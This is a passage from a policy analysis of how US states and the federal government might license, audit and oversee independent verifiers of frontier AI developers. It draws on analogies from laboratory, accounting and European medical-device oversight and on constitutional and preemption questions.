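Virginia began with a more ambitious plan. VPAP's *HB797* (2026) describes the bill as introduced, under which the Virginia Information Technologies Agency would have licensed IVOs. By late February, a Senate committee was considering a substitute, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026), that called only for a study. The governor approved the study on April 8, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). The companion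 bill, SB 384, became the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*, which orders the same study.

The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) directs the Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study how serious the risks are, whether anyone can measure them, what other states do and what a verification system would cost. The commission must examine licensing only if it first recommends having a verification system. Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study works as intended, but the commission is free to advise against one.

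### What a state safe harbor is worth

A state can excuse a developer from liability only under its own law. If an AI product made in California injures someone in Ohio, the court must first decide which state's law applies. Courts often choose the law of the state where the injury happened or the state with the closest connection to the dispute. Even the complete defense in the first version of SB 813 would therefore have protected developers mainly from claims under California law.

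Connecticut's reward has a similar limit. SB 5 governs when Connecticut judges admit a verification as evidence, but courts generally follow their own rules of evidence, so an Ohio judge would look to Ohio's. An earlier committee version of SB 5 also contained a separate safe harbor for businesses that use AI, which protected them only from two Connecticut statutes, on data privacy and unfair trade practices (summarized in Connecticut General Assembly, 2026).

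Suppose that a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that leads to $1 billion in valid claims, spread across the country by population. Suppose also that a safe harbor would halve what the developer has to pay on the claims it covers, and that verification costs $5 million a year:

| Where the safe harbor applies | Share of claims | Saving if the accident happens | Expected saving per year |
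|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | About 1.1% | $5.5 million | $110,000 |
| California | About 12% | $60 million | $1.2 million |
| Every state | 100% | $500 million | $10 million |

The developer would pay for verification if every state offered the safe harbor, but not if only California did. States with half the country's population would have to offer it for the developer to break even. The real rewards in California and Connecticut are also much weaker than the one in this example, since neither guarantees that a developer will owe less.

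A safe harbor is worth more to a company whose customers mostly live in one state. A Connecticut hospital chain with its own diagnostic AI might find the pilot quite attractive, because most of its patients would probably sue in Connecticut. Frontier developers have customers across many states, and their accidents would spread furthest. State safe harbors therefore give the weakest incentive to the developers whose participation matters most for verifying catastrophic risk.

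Some benefits of verification cross state lines. Fathom describes Connecticut's verification as a trusted seal of approval, and a customer in Texas could rely on it as much as one in Hartford. An insurer might also offer a lower premium. But these benefits depend on people believing the verifier is strict, and a new pilot with five verifiers has no reputation yet.

Penalties depend less on what other states do than rewards do. Illinois can fine a developer for skipping an audit even if no other state requires one, as long as the developer is subject to Illinois law (how far the Constitution lets a state's law reach is a separate matter). A single state that wants frontier developers to undergo verification will therefore be more effective if it requires verification than if it offers legal protection for it.

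### One developer, two states

By January 1, 2027, a San Francisco developer with $2 billion in revenue that sells its models in Illinois, for example, must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency and pay its share of the cost of administering the law. Its audit duty begins a year later.

The company may not be able to use a California-registered auditor for its first Illinois audit, because California doesn't have to open its registry until January 1, 2029. In 2028 it would have to judge for itself which firms were competent and independent enough to meet Illinois's requirements.

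For the 2029 audit, the developer hires a firm registered in California. Illinois will not accept that registration as proof of competence, so the firm must also have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety. An accounting firm registered in California could fail to meet the Illinois requirement.

Illinois and California also have different independence rules. Illinois would disqualify a firm that owned even a tiny amount of the developer's stock, while California would disqualify it only if the holding could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. California would also forbid a firm that had helped design the developer's pathogen test from auditing that test. Illinois has no explicit rule on this, but its requirement of an independent audit under generally accepted standards might lead to the same result.

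It is unclear whether California's rules would apply to an audit done for Illinois. AB 1405 covers audits of controls necessary for compliance with "state law," which probably means California law, since the bill has auditors list the California laws they work under. But SB 53 also requires this developer to comply with its published framework, so an auditor who checks the framework for Illinois is examining the same controls that California law requires. AB 1405 also doesn't impede or delay audits required by statutes that became operative earlier, which may or may not cover another state's statute. The safest course is to hire a registered auditor and follow both sets of rules.

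One report could satisfy both Illinois and California, because their requirements overlap heavily and don't conflict. Illinois requires the auditor to say whether the company substantially complied, explain any material departures, assess the company's internal controls, describe the audit's methods, and list the people involved and their conflicts of interest. California requires the scope and results, a remedy for each deficiency where appropriate, and an account of anything the auditor couldn't examine. The auditor would sign the report, certify the results for Illinois, and add a dated statement that the audit followed California's rules.

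The report would satisfy the developer's audit duty in Illinois. California has no such duty, so there the report would only need to meet the rules for auditors. It would not count as an IVO's assessment of the model's risks. SB 813 tells the agency to accept audits prepared for substantially similar requirements where practicable, but the requirements in that section concern organizations applying to become IVOs, so the provision may help auditors more than developers.

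A report prepared only for California would be less useful in Illinois. The Illinois law lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal law that the state has approved, but it has no such procedure for another state's law. The lack of one matters little as long as the auditor's report includes everything Illinois requires. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork. For this developer, at least, meeting both the California and Illinois audit rules takes a few extra pages and a more careful choice of auditor.

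Connecticut would be more difficult for the developer. Under the pilot, it could use a verification as evidence only if the verification came from an approved IVO and the harm was within that IVO's agreed scope. If its auditor wasn't one of the five approved IVOs, the developer would have to hire another firm, and it would probably decide that the benefit wasn't worth the cost.

Suppose the 2029 audit finds that the developer released a model before completing a pathogen test required by its own framework. If the auditor delivers the report on June 1, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy by July 1. The Illinois attorney general could then seek a penalty. California couldn't have required the developer to commission the audit or publish the result, but its attorney general could also read the report and might consider whether the same failure violated SB 53.

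## Shared oversight: models that divide the work between levels

Some backers of the state laws would prefer a federal one. Rep. Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, acknowledged that federal action would be preferable, according to the law firm Akerman. When Governor Pritzker signed the bill, he said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation," the Springfield Business Journal reported. CSIS sees a role for both levels. It regards state laws as test beds that should inform a federal law, and thinks letting them develop could bring that law sooner.

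In these views, the states act first and Congress acts later. Both levels could also have permanent roles. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act moves toward this by leaving stronger state laws in place, but a federal minimum standard doesn't settle who inspects verifiers or whether one state must accept a verifier that another has approved.

Older systems handle the second problem in two ways. Under deemed status, one authority accepts another body's approval as meeting its own requirement, usually with conditions. Under mutual recognition, a group of authorities accept one another's approvals. US oversight of clinical laboratories uses deemed status, and European oversight of medical devices uses mutual recognition. US accounting instead requires some auditors to meet the requirements of both levels.

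### Clinical laboratories: a federal floor with exempt states

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) require laboratories to hold a federal certificate to test human specimens for diagnosis or treatment. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, runs the program. Medicare pays only for tests by certified laboratories, so few laboratories can do without the certificate.

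A laboratory can have government inspectors check it or choose a private accreditor that the federal government has approved. The accreditor's requirements may be stricter than the federal ones, according to CMS's *Understanding CLIA Certification, Accreditation & Test Complexity*. If the accreditor withdraws the laboratory's accreditation, the laboratory keeps its certificate for up to 45 days under CMS's *Subpart E*, unless CMS acts sooner.

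A state can also take over laboratory oversight from the federal government. The Federal Register's *Medicare, Medicaid, and CLIA Programs* (2024) describes how Washington State did so. It sent CMS a detailed comparison of its rules with the federal rules, and explained how it inspects laboratories, investigates complaints and monitors proficiency testing, in which a laboratory analyzes samples whose correct results the test provider already knows. CMS then checked that the state's requirements were at least as strict as its own and that the state had the authority and resources to enforce them.

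Washington State also had to let federal inspectors into its laboratories and act on any violations they found. It must tell CMS within 10 days about a deficiency that puts patients in immediate danger, and within 30 days about any sanction against a laboratory. In return, CMS exempted the state's licensed laboratories from the federal requirements until April 1, 2028. An exemption can last at most six years.

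Federal inspectors still check a representative sample of the exempt laboratories. The state pays for these visits, for investigating complaints that prove justified, and for 1.9% of the program's general overhead, which matches the state's share of the nation's laboratories. Wrong test results harm patients first, but the state also has a stake in good oversight, because CMS can end the exemption if the state's rules or inspections fall short or if it doesn't pay.

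CMS reported no significant differences between the state's findings and its own. This is encouraging, but the state's inspectors knew they were being watched, because federal inspectors mostly accompanied them. Surprise visits after the state's inspections would have been a harder test.

Only Washington and New York had exemptions in August 2025, according to CMS's *List of Exempt States Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA)* (2025). New York has had one since 1995, as its public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center, explains. Most states evidently don't think running their own program is worth the trouble and expense. The Washington State Department of Health also lets approved private accreditors inspect some of the laboratories it licenses.

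For AI, Congress would set minimum requirements for verifiers, and the Commerce Department would license them except in states with equally strict programs. Illinois would not qualify today, because no official there approves an auditor in advance. California's designation program might qualify once the state has written its criteria. Federal officials could join some of the assessments and test verifiers' proficiency by giving them a model with planted weaknesses.

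A CLIA exemption covers laboratories in the exempt state. If an AI exemption worked the same way, California would oversee the verification of many of the leading developers. A federal agency can more easily tolerate some mistakes by a state with 1.9% of the laboratories than by a state with half of the frontier developers, so it would have to check California's work much more closely.

### Accountants: state licenses and federal inspections

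State boards license certified public accountants (CPAs), and no federal license exists. *Auditing and Its Regulators* (Lyke, 2003), a report for Congress, describes the system after the Enron scandal. The boards required a uniform examination and, in most states, five years of college and 30 to 40 hours of continuing education a year. They could suspend or revoke a license. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, required public companies to have independent accountants audit their financial statements, but it had historically relied on the accountants' own professional association to oversee the auditors.

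This arrangement failed in 2001 and 2002, when Enron and WorldCom collapsed after publishing misleading accounts. *Remarks to the Council of Institutional Investors Informal Accounting and Auditing Group*, a speech by a PCAOB board member, puts shareholders' losses at about $67 billion for Enron and $180 billion for WorldCom, and says auditors had given no real warning. A jury convicted Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction, but by then the firm had given up its licenses in every state and largely ceased to exist.

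State boards could always discipline Andersen's accountants, but no inspector independent of the profession regularly examined audits before a company collapsed. In July 2002 Congress created one, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Auditors of public companies must register with it and accept its standards, inspections and discipline (Center for Audit Quality, 2021). The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members, approves its budget and hears appeals, according to LibreTexts' *Creation of the PCAOB*.

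The largest accounting firms had generally opposed strict outside oversight, arguing that a new regulator would be cumbersome and lack professional expertise. California's business groups raised similar objections to the commission in SB 813.

Congress left the state boards in place. An accountant who audits only local charities needs a state license but isn't overseen by the PCAOB, while a firm that audits public companies must satisfy both regulators. A state can take away an accountant's license, and the PCAOB can bar a firm from auditing public companies. This division fits the economics of spillovers fairly well, since a bad audit of a local charity mostly hurts people nearby, while a bad audit of a public company can hurt shareholders across the country, as happened with Enron.

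Clients can also sue auditors for breach of contract, and investors can sometimes sue them for damages or under federal securities law. Lyke notes that in some states, unless the auditor committed fraud or gross negligence, an investor must show that the auditor actually foresaw the investor's reliance on the audit. Investors therefore still bear some of the losses. Andersen's collapse reduced the five largest accounting firms to four, which shows how losing one verifier can shrink a concentrated market.

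The federal layer has critics. In an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, someone who served on the PCAOB's board for more than four years complains that its budget grew by 40% between 2022 and 2025 and that its inspectors care too much about paperwork. The inspectors have found more deficiencies even as fewer companies have had to correct their accounts. The article treats this as evidence of box-ticking, but stricter inspections could also produce this pattern by making auditors more careful. The article's preferred reform, moving the board's work into the SEC, would keep federal oversight.

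For AI, California's registry could do the job of the state boards, and a federal office could inspect registered auditors' work for frontier developers by reading their records and repeating some of their tests. If ten developers each received one compliance audit and two IVO reports a year, the office would have 30 audits and reports to examine. The PCAOB inspected 930 audits in 2024, so a much smaller office could probably inspect them all. This would also fill a gap in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, under which no official regularly inspects the unlicensed firms that do the annual audits.

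### Medical devices in Europe: one approval for every market

In the European Union, private companies called notified bodies assess medium- and high-risk medical devices. A national authority designates each body and can withdraw the designation. A manufacturer may choose a notified body in another country, and the certificate lets it sell the device throughout the Union. If one authority designates an incompetent body, the mistake can affect patients in every member country.

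Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, chose the German notified body TÜV Rheinland. PIP told the assessors that it used medical-grade silicone, but it filled many implants with a cheaper industrial kind. ANSM (2020), the French medicines regulator, reports that French inspectors found many irregularities at the company in June 2001. PIP's answers satisfied the inspectors, and samples passed their tests. The authorities didn't schedule another inspection in the following years and left the regular checks to TÜV.

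Those checks were easy to cheat. According to the European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014), notified bodies always announced their audits in advance and nobody tested the implants in a laboratory. An unusual number of ruptures led to an investigation. ANSM's *Situation Update on Checking Procedures* (2020) records that French inspectors visited PIP in March 2010 and found a different gel from the one the company had declared. The regulator suspended sales on March 29.

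Up to 400,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants, including about 40,000 in the United Kingdom and 30,000 in France, where the factory was. The Commission's scientific advisers later found no convincing medical reason to remove intact implants, so the physical harm may have been smaller than people feared. But the oversight system would have been just as slow to detect a more dangerous gel.

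PIP had gone out of business, so many women turned to TÜV for compensation. A French court found TÜV negligent, according to CMS Law's *French PIP/TÜV decision*. But Medtech Insight's *European Court Weighs In On TÜV Rheinland PIP Case* (2017) reported that the liability of notified bodies was still unsettled in 2017. Patients therefore bore much of the cost of the mistake for at least seven years.

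The inspections that followed the PIP case are better evidence that Europe had a weak national authority than the case itself, because a determined fraud might have fooled a strong one. The Commission first asked countries to review their own notified bodies. By the end of 2012, nearly all the countries with notified bodies for high-risk devices had confirmed those bodies' designations, although at least eight had ordered corrections or limited what a notified body could assess.

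From early 2013, experts from other countries and Commission staff joined national officials in examining notified bodies in 22 of the 23 countries that had them. The teams found between five and 20 faults at every notified body, and major faults in about half of the countries. Common problems included poor evidence of staff qualifications and superficial reviews of manufacturers' clinical data. Only five of 22 notified bodies had carried out unannounced audits, though most of the others had the contractual right to.

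At least five of the first twelve notified bodies to go through the joint audits faced sanctions, according to *Notified bodies dropping like flies* (Maxwell, 2013). At one notified body, inspectors had 689 certificates checked, which led to the suspension of 45 and the withdrawal of 18, or about 9% in total, according to EU Reporter. Each of those 63 certificates had given access to the whole European market.

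The European Commission made joint assessments compulsory in 2013. A country could then designate a notified body only after experts from the Commission and other countries had helped examine it. Every other country could read the report. One of the first five compulsory assessments led to a refusal. The Commission later concluded that joint assessments had made countries interpret the criteria more consistently, though it was judging its own program.

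Fathom's plan for mutual recognition between states would create a similar system for AI. If Connecticut approved a verifier, every other participating state would accept it, so a developer looking for a lenient verifier would need to find only one participating state that vets verifiers carelessly.

If ten states take part and each has a 5% chance of approving an incompetent verifier, the chance that at least one does so is about 40%, assuming their mistakes are unrelated. Joint inspections that halved each state's chance of error would lower the overall chance to about 22%. That is a big improvement, but mutual recognition would still be much riskier than one would expect from any single state's record.

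States could send experts to one another's inspections and invite CAISI to join. They would probably have to make this compulsory, since voluntary cooperation was patchy even in Europe. When national authorities there tried a joint project to inspect devices already on the market, only ten countries responded and six delivered full reports.

If legislators adapted these systems to AI, the responsibilities would look roughly like this:

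| | Laboratory version | Accounting version | European version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits a verifier | Commerce, or a state with an equivalent program | A state, plus a federal office for frontier work | Any participating state, after a joint inspection |
| Who can remove it | Commerce or the exempt state; Commerce can also end the exemption | The state or the federal office, each from the work it controls | The state that admitted it |
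| Who pays for a mistake | The public first; the state pays for federal checks and may lose its program | The public, and the verifier if victims can sue it | People in every participating state, and the verifier if courts hold it liable |

### What AI laws already borrow

California's SB 53 contains a limited form of deemed status. According to the statute's text on the legal site Counsel Stack, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's rules on reporting critical safety incidents. The federal standard must have reporting rules at least substantially equivalent to the state's and be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead.

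California keeps some control. A developer that violates the federal standard it has chosen also violates state law, and the office must revoke the designation if the standard is no longer equivalent. For example, if a federal agency extended its reporting deadline from 72 hours to 60 days, the office would have to revoke the designation, because the state's normal deadline is 15 days.

California's statute accepts only federal standards, and only for incident reporting, so a developer would still need to publish its safety framework under California's rules. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* calls this "federal deference" but gives the EU's AI Act as an example of a standard that California would accept, which goes beyond the statute. The Illinois General Assembly's text of a separate bill, SB 3444, would let a developer meet one of the bill's duties by agreeing to follow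 safety rules adopted under the EU's act.

New York copied California's approach but added a useful condition. A developer that reports to a federal agency must send New York a copy of the report at the same time, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

Illinois goes further than either state. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, a developer can satisfy the whole act, including its audit duty, by following a federal regime that the state has designated. The federal regime must also require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* both note that the other two states' laws lack this condition.

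Equivalence may be hard to judge. Suppose Congress passed a version of the FRONTIER Act that kept the July bill's size thresholds but did not preempt Illinois. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in AI spending would need an audit in Illinois but not under the federal law. Illinois officials would have to decide whether a federal regime that exempts this developer is still equivalent. Even if they accepted it for larger developers, they would have good reason to keep requiring an audit of this one.

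The VET AI Act would have the federal government write guidelines for verification without licensing anyone. Senators John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, and Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican, introduced the current version in July 2025. Capito describes the guidelines as voluntary in a statement from her office. Hickenlooper had earlier summed up the idea as "Trust, but Verify," and wants evaluators to do for AI what auditors do in finance, according to his office.

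The U.S. Senate's *VET Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) would give NIST one year to write the guidelines and require it to review them at least every two years. Within 90 days after the guidelines are published, the Commerce Department would set up a committee of up to 20 people to advise on verifiers' qualifications, independence and professional licensing. The committee would report a year later, about two years and three months after enactment. The department would also study whether existing verifiers have enough staff, tools and computing power, and whether laboratories that NIST already accredits could test AI.

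This would suit states that want to license verifiers but don't know what to ask of them. California's agency could use the guidelines when writing its criteria for IVOs, and Illinois could use them to interpret "demonstrated competence." But a state could ignore them, so the act would not set a minimum standard. The subjects it lists for the guidelines include privacy and dataset quality but not biological weapons or loss of control, so NIST would need to go well beyond the list to help with catastrophic risk.

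The bill is unlikely to pass soon. MeriTalk reported that an earlier version cleared a Senate committee in the previous Congress, but LegiScan's *VET Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists no action on the current version since it was introduced and referred to committee on the same day. The bill will expire in early January, as will the July FRONTIER Act.

### Would each level blame the other?

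When two governments share a job, each may work less hard because it expects the other to catch mistakes, and each can blame the other after a disaster. Suppose one overseer working alone catches a bad verifier 70% of the time. Two overseers that each worked as hard as that, and whose mistakes were unrelated, would catch it 91% of the time. But if each relaxed until its own chance fell to 45%, together they would catch it only about 70% of the time, which is no safer than one overseer alone and adds expense and confusion.

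PIP illustrates this danger. The French authorities could have inspected the factory again after 2001, and TÜV could have arrived unannounced. Neither had a firm duty to do so, and each could reasonably say that the other was also responsible. The rules for overseeing American laboratories are clearer. Washington State must inspect each laboratory every 24 months and report dangerous deficiencies within 10 days, and federal inspectors check a sample. This makes it fairly easy to tell which of them has failed to do its part.

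Giving all the oversight to one government would not end blame-shifting. A federal office that licensed every verifier could still blame a verifier for missing a flaw, or Congress for a small budget. Before Enron collapsed, the SEC left most of the inspection of auditors to the accounting profession and shared none of it with another government. Blame-shifting is therefore a problem for any system that relies on private verifiers, though a second government adds one more party to blame.

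SB 53's provision on federal standards shows how easily this could happen with AI. A developer that reported an incident late to a federal agency would also violate California law, but California might never find out, because the statute doesn't require the developer or the agency to tell the state. The agency could assume that California would seek a penalty, even though the state might not know about the violation. New York's requirement to send a copy would fix this with almost no extra work.

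Removing a bad verifier needs equally clear rules. Under the July FRONTIER Act, removal would be the Under Secretary's job alone, even in states whose attorneys general had opted in to receive reports, so it would at least be clear who was responsible. A shared system could add a deadline. If Connecticut found that a verifier had hidden a failed test, for example, the federal office would have 30 days to suspend the verifier or publish its reasons for not doing so. In the meantime, Connecticut could bar the verifier from its own program.

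## What the Constitution and federal preemption allow

Every plan for sharing oversight depends on states being allowed to regulate verification. A court is most likely to test this in Illinois, because the state will require audits of companies whose staff, computers and customers are mostly elsewhere. A developer could challenge the requirement under the Constitution, and the federal government could try to block it in court or override it with a new law.

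### Can Illinois require an audit of a model sold nationwide?

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred that states may not obstruct that commerce even when Congress has done nothing, a rule lawyers call the dormant Commerce Clause. A state law that discriminates against out-of-state businesses almost always fails. An evenhanded law usually survives, but under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) a court can strike it down if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In that case Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona instead of at its plant in California, mainly so that Arizona's name would appear on the boxes. Complying would have cost the grower about $200,000.

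Challengers also used to argue that a state law was invalid if its practical effect was to control business in other states. The Supreme Court rejected the broad form of this argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), a challenge to the California pork law that Frazier compares with AI regulation. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork, but the state raises very few pigs, so farmers elsewhere bear most of the cost of its confinement rules. All nine justices agreed that effects on other states don't by themselves make a law invalid.

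Five justices thought the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden under *Pike*. The producers still lost because one of the five, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, thought judges couldn't weigh the farmers' costs against California's moral objection to cruelty. Six justices would let courts weigh a law's burdens against its benefits in at least some cases, so a developer could still bring a *Pike* claim against Illinois.

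A claim that the Illinois law discriminates against out-of-state companies would probably fail, because the law treats a Chicago developer and a San Francisco developer alike. Most of the companies that Illinois will audit have their headquarters elsewhere, but in 1978 the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland law that barred oil producers from running gas stations, even though Maryland had no oil producers and the whole burden fell on out-of-state companies. The result would be different if Illinois accepted audits only from Illinois firms.

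The Constitution also limits whom Illinois can regulate. In 1982 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that let state officials block corporate takeovers even when the shareholders selling their stock lived in other states. The Court left that decision in place in *Ross*, describing the law as one that directly regulated transactions with no connection to the state. A developer with no customers, staff or other business in Illinois would therefore have a strong defense against a fine, but one that sells its model there would not, even if it trained and tested the model entirely in California.

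The remaining question is how the burdens compare with the benefits. Suppose six developers each spend $5 million a year on Illinois audits, $30 million in total, and the audits avert $500 million of expected harm across the country. Based on the state's share of the population, Illinois residents would receive nearly $20 million of that benefit. Courts applying *Pike* count only local benefits, so Illinois could do worse under this test than in a policy analysis, which would also count the much larger benefit to the rest of the country. But a $30 million burden is not clearly excessive relative to a $20 million benefit, especially when nobody can rule out that the true benefit is twice as large.

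Harvard Law Review's online essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* offers a further defense of state AI laws. In the *Pataki* case, a federal court struck down a New York law on adult content online because website owners could not tell which visitors were in New York and would have had to change their sites for everyone. Companies can now locate their users and adjust their products state by state. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court recognized how much the internet had changed when it upheld a Texas law on age checks for pornography sites. *Paxton* was a free-speech case, but the essay argues that the same reasoning weakens the claim that state AI laws burden interstate commerce.

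This argument works better for chatbots than for audits. A company can turn off a chatbot feature in Illinois, but an auditor can't examine its pathogen testing for Illinois alone, because the same testing covers every state. The developer must either accept an audit of its whole safety program or leave the state. Illinois can argue more simply that a compliance audit doesn't change the model that people in other states use. A state that required developers to satisfy its own verifier before releasing a model would impose a much heavier burden. If two such states reached opposite conclusions about the same safeguard, a developer would have a serious constitutional case.

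Illinois would therefore probably win a Commerce Clause challenge to its audit duty. It may also be some time before anyone brings one, since Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the bill before it passed (Zimmermann 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

### Is a compulsory report compelled speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, a state can fairly easily require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services. If the state makes a company express an opinion on a disputed subject, courts usually demand a much stronger justification.

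In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against two of the state's reporting laws. One made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The other made online businesses assess the risk that their services would expose children to harmful content. The court thought both laws probably violated the First Amendment because they drew companies into giving opinions on contested subjects. The risk assessments were confidential and went only to the attorney general, so keeping safety reports confidential would not necessarily protect a law that requires them.

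A developer could make much the same argument about a safety framework, in which it must explain what it considers a catastrophic risk and how much of that risk it will accept. The state could reply that it is concerned with the danger of weapons and cyberattacks, not the opinions people post online. This is a good distinction, but the developer could answer that instructions for making a pathogen are also information. The Ninth Circuit's decisions don't bind the federal courts in Illinois.

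The compliance audit is easier to defend than the framework because whether a company ran the test it promised is a question of fact. An adequacy assessment is harder to defend because a developer would have to publish a verifier's opinion that its safeguards were too weak, even if the developer sincerely disagreed. A state could reduce this problem by publishing the verifier's report itself and letting the developer respond. A court that struck down the publication duty could still leave the audit in place.

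This objection can seem odd as a matter of policy, because legislators often choose disclosure rules to interfere less with a business than they would by telling it what to build. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. But disclosure rules are the most exposed to a free-speech challenge.

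The objection is also no reason to prefer federal oversight, since the First Amendment binds Congress too. The July FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish frameworks, audit reports and IVO assessments on their own websites, so it would face the same arguments as the state laws.

### What the President can do without Congress

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) complains that state rules form a patchwork, build ideological bias into models and sometimes regulate beyond the state's borders. The order gave several federal agencies work to do:

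| Agency | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force to sue over state AI laws | 30 days |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state laws | 90 days |
| Commerce Department | Deny some broadband money to the states on that list | 90 days |
| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that alter truthful AI outputs | 90 days |
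| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Start considering a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws | 90 days after Commerce names the onerous laws |

None of this cancels a state law. Federal law displaces state law when Congress passes a statute, or when an agency makes a rule under power that Congress gave it. The President's preference for a different policy isn't enough, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, the authority to bring lawsuits can't replace the authority to make law.

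Attorney General Pam Bondi launched the task force on January 9, 2026, according to BakerHostetler's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*. A state law remains in force until a court blocks it, according to JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force*. The order doesn't require Commerce to refer a law to the task force first, although the JD Supra article says it does. The order tells the task force to challenge state laws "including, if appropriate," those on the Commerce list.

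xAI sued on April 9 to block Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which the executive order had singled out. The Justice Department moved to join the suit later that month, without waiting for the Commerce Department's list. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted that Commerce still hadn't published the list in April, though it had been due on March 11. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes the intervention as apparently the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

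The Justice Department alleged that Colorado violated the Equal Protection Clause by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between races and sexes, while allowing some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Although the order had objected to states regulating beyond their borders, the department's complaint did not raise interstate effects, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The equal protection argument would not work against Illinois, since an audit of pathogen tests doesn't classify anyone by race or sex.

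Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had decided whether to block it. On May 14, the legislature replaced the law with a version that companies must follow from January 1, 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026), so the department never had to win its constitutional argument. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a federal proposal in July still cited the old law, two months after its repeal.

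The department supported xAI again in August, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make realistic nude images of people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). xAI argued that the ban violated the First Amendment. On September 4, a federal judge refused to block it, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law before suing and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed. A developer that waits until shortly before the Illinois audit begins in 2028 to challenge it could face the same problem, but the ruling reveals little about whether the audit is constitutional.

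Neither case concerned private verification or tested the Commerce Clause argument in the executive order. The FCC's disclosure standard is the closest of the agencies' tasks to verification. But the FCC regulates communications, and it would have to show that Congress gave it power over AI developers' safety reports. The Federal Trade Commission's task is less relevant, because an audit doesn't require a model to change a truthful answer.

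The administration may have more influence over states through federal grants than through lawsuits. The order tells agencies to consider limiting some grants to states that either have no conflicting AI law or agree not to enforce theirs while they receive the money. If Illinois accepted a three-year grant on those terms in 2027, it might have to suspend its audits until 2030, even if it never repealed its law. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that Congress must authorize such conditions, and that they must be clear and related to the purpose of the grant. Audits for catastrophic risk seem to have little to do with a grant for rural broadband. Still, a state that needs the money might accept the conditions before a court rules on them.

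### What section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would displace

Unlike the President, Congress has the power to preempt state law. Section 9 of the July bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still protect children from AI, regulate businesses that use it, set rules for their own purchases and apply general laws that don't target developers.

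The Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that Congress can't order state legislatures to pass or not pass laws, but Congress can give private companies a right to be free of certain state rules. Section 9 appears to do this for developers, so states have better arguments from the wording of the clause than from the Constitution.

The June draft's preemption was broader than Section 9's but would have lasted only three years. It would have blocked any state law that specifically regulated the development of an AI model. The Future of Privacy Forum expected it to affect the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois most, and warned that rules on development would often be hard to separate from rules on deployment. Section 9 avoids some of that difficulty by listing the subjects it covers, but it has no expiry date.

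Under section 9, a state could apparently order developers to test every new model for its ability to help make pathogens, because a duty to run a test isn't one of the three covered subjects. But it could not require the developer to publish the result, or require an outsider to check that the developer had run the test, so the state would have to rely on its own investigators.

### Which state laws are "new"?

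The bill doesn't define "new." The word might refer to time, so that states could keep the duties they had already imposed but not add to them. Or it might mean additional to the federal duties, in which case a state would have to stop enforcing even an old law where it required more than Congress does.

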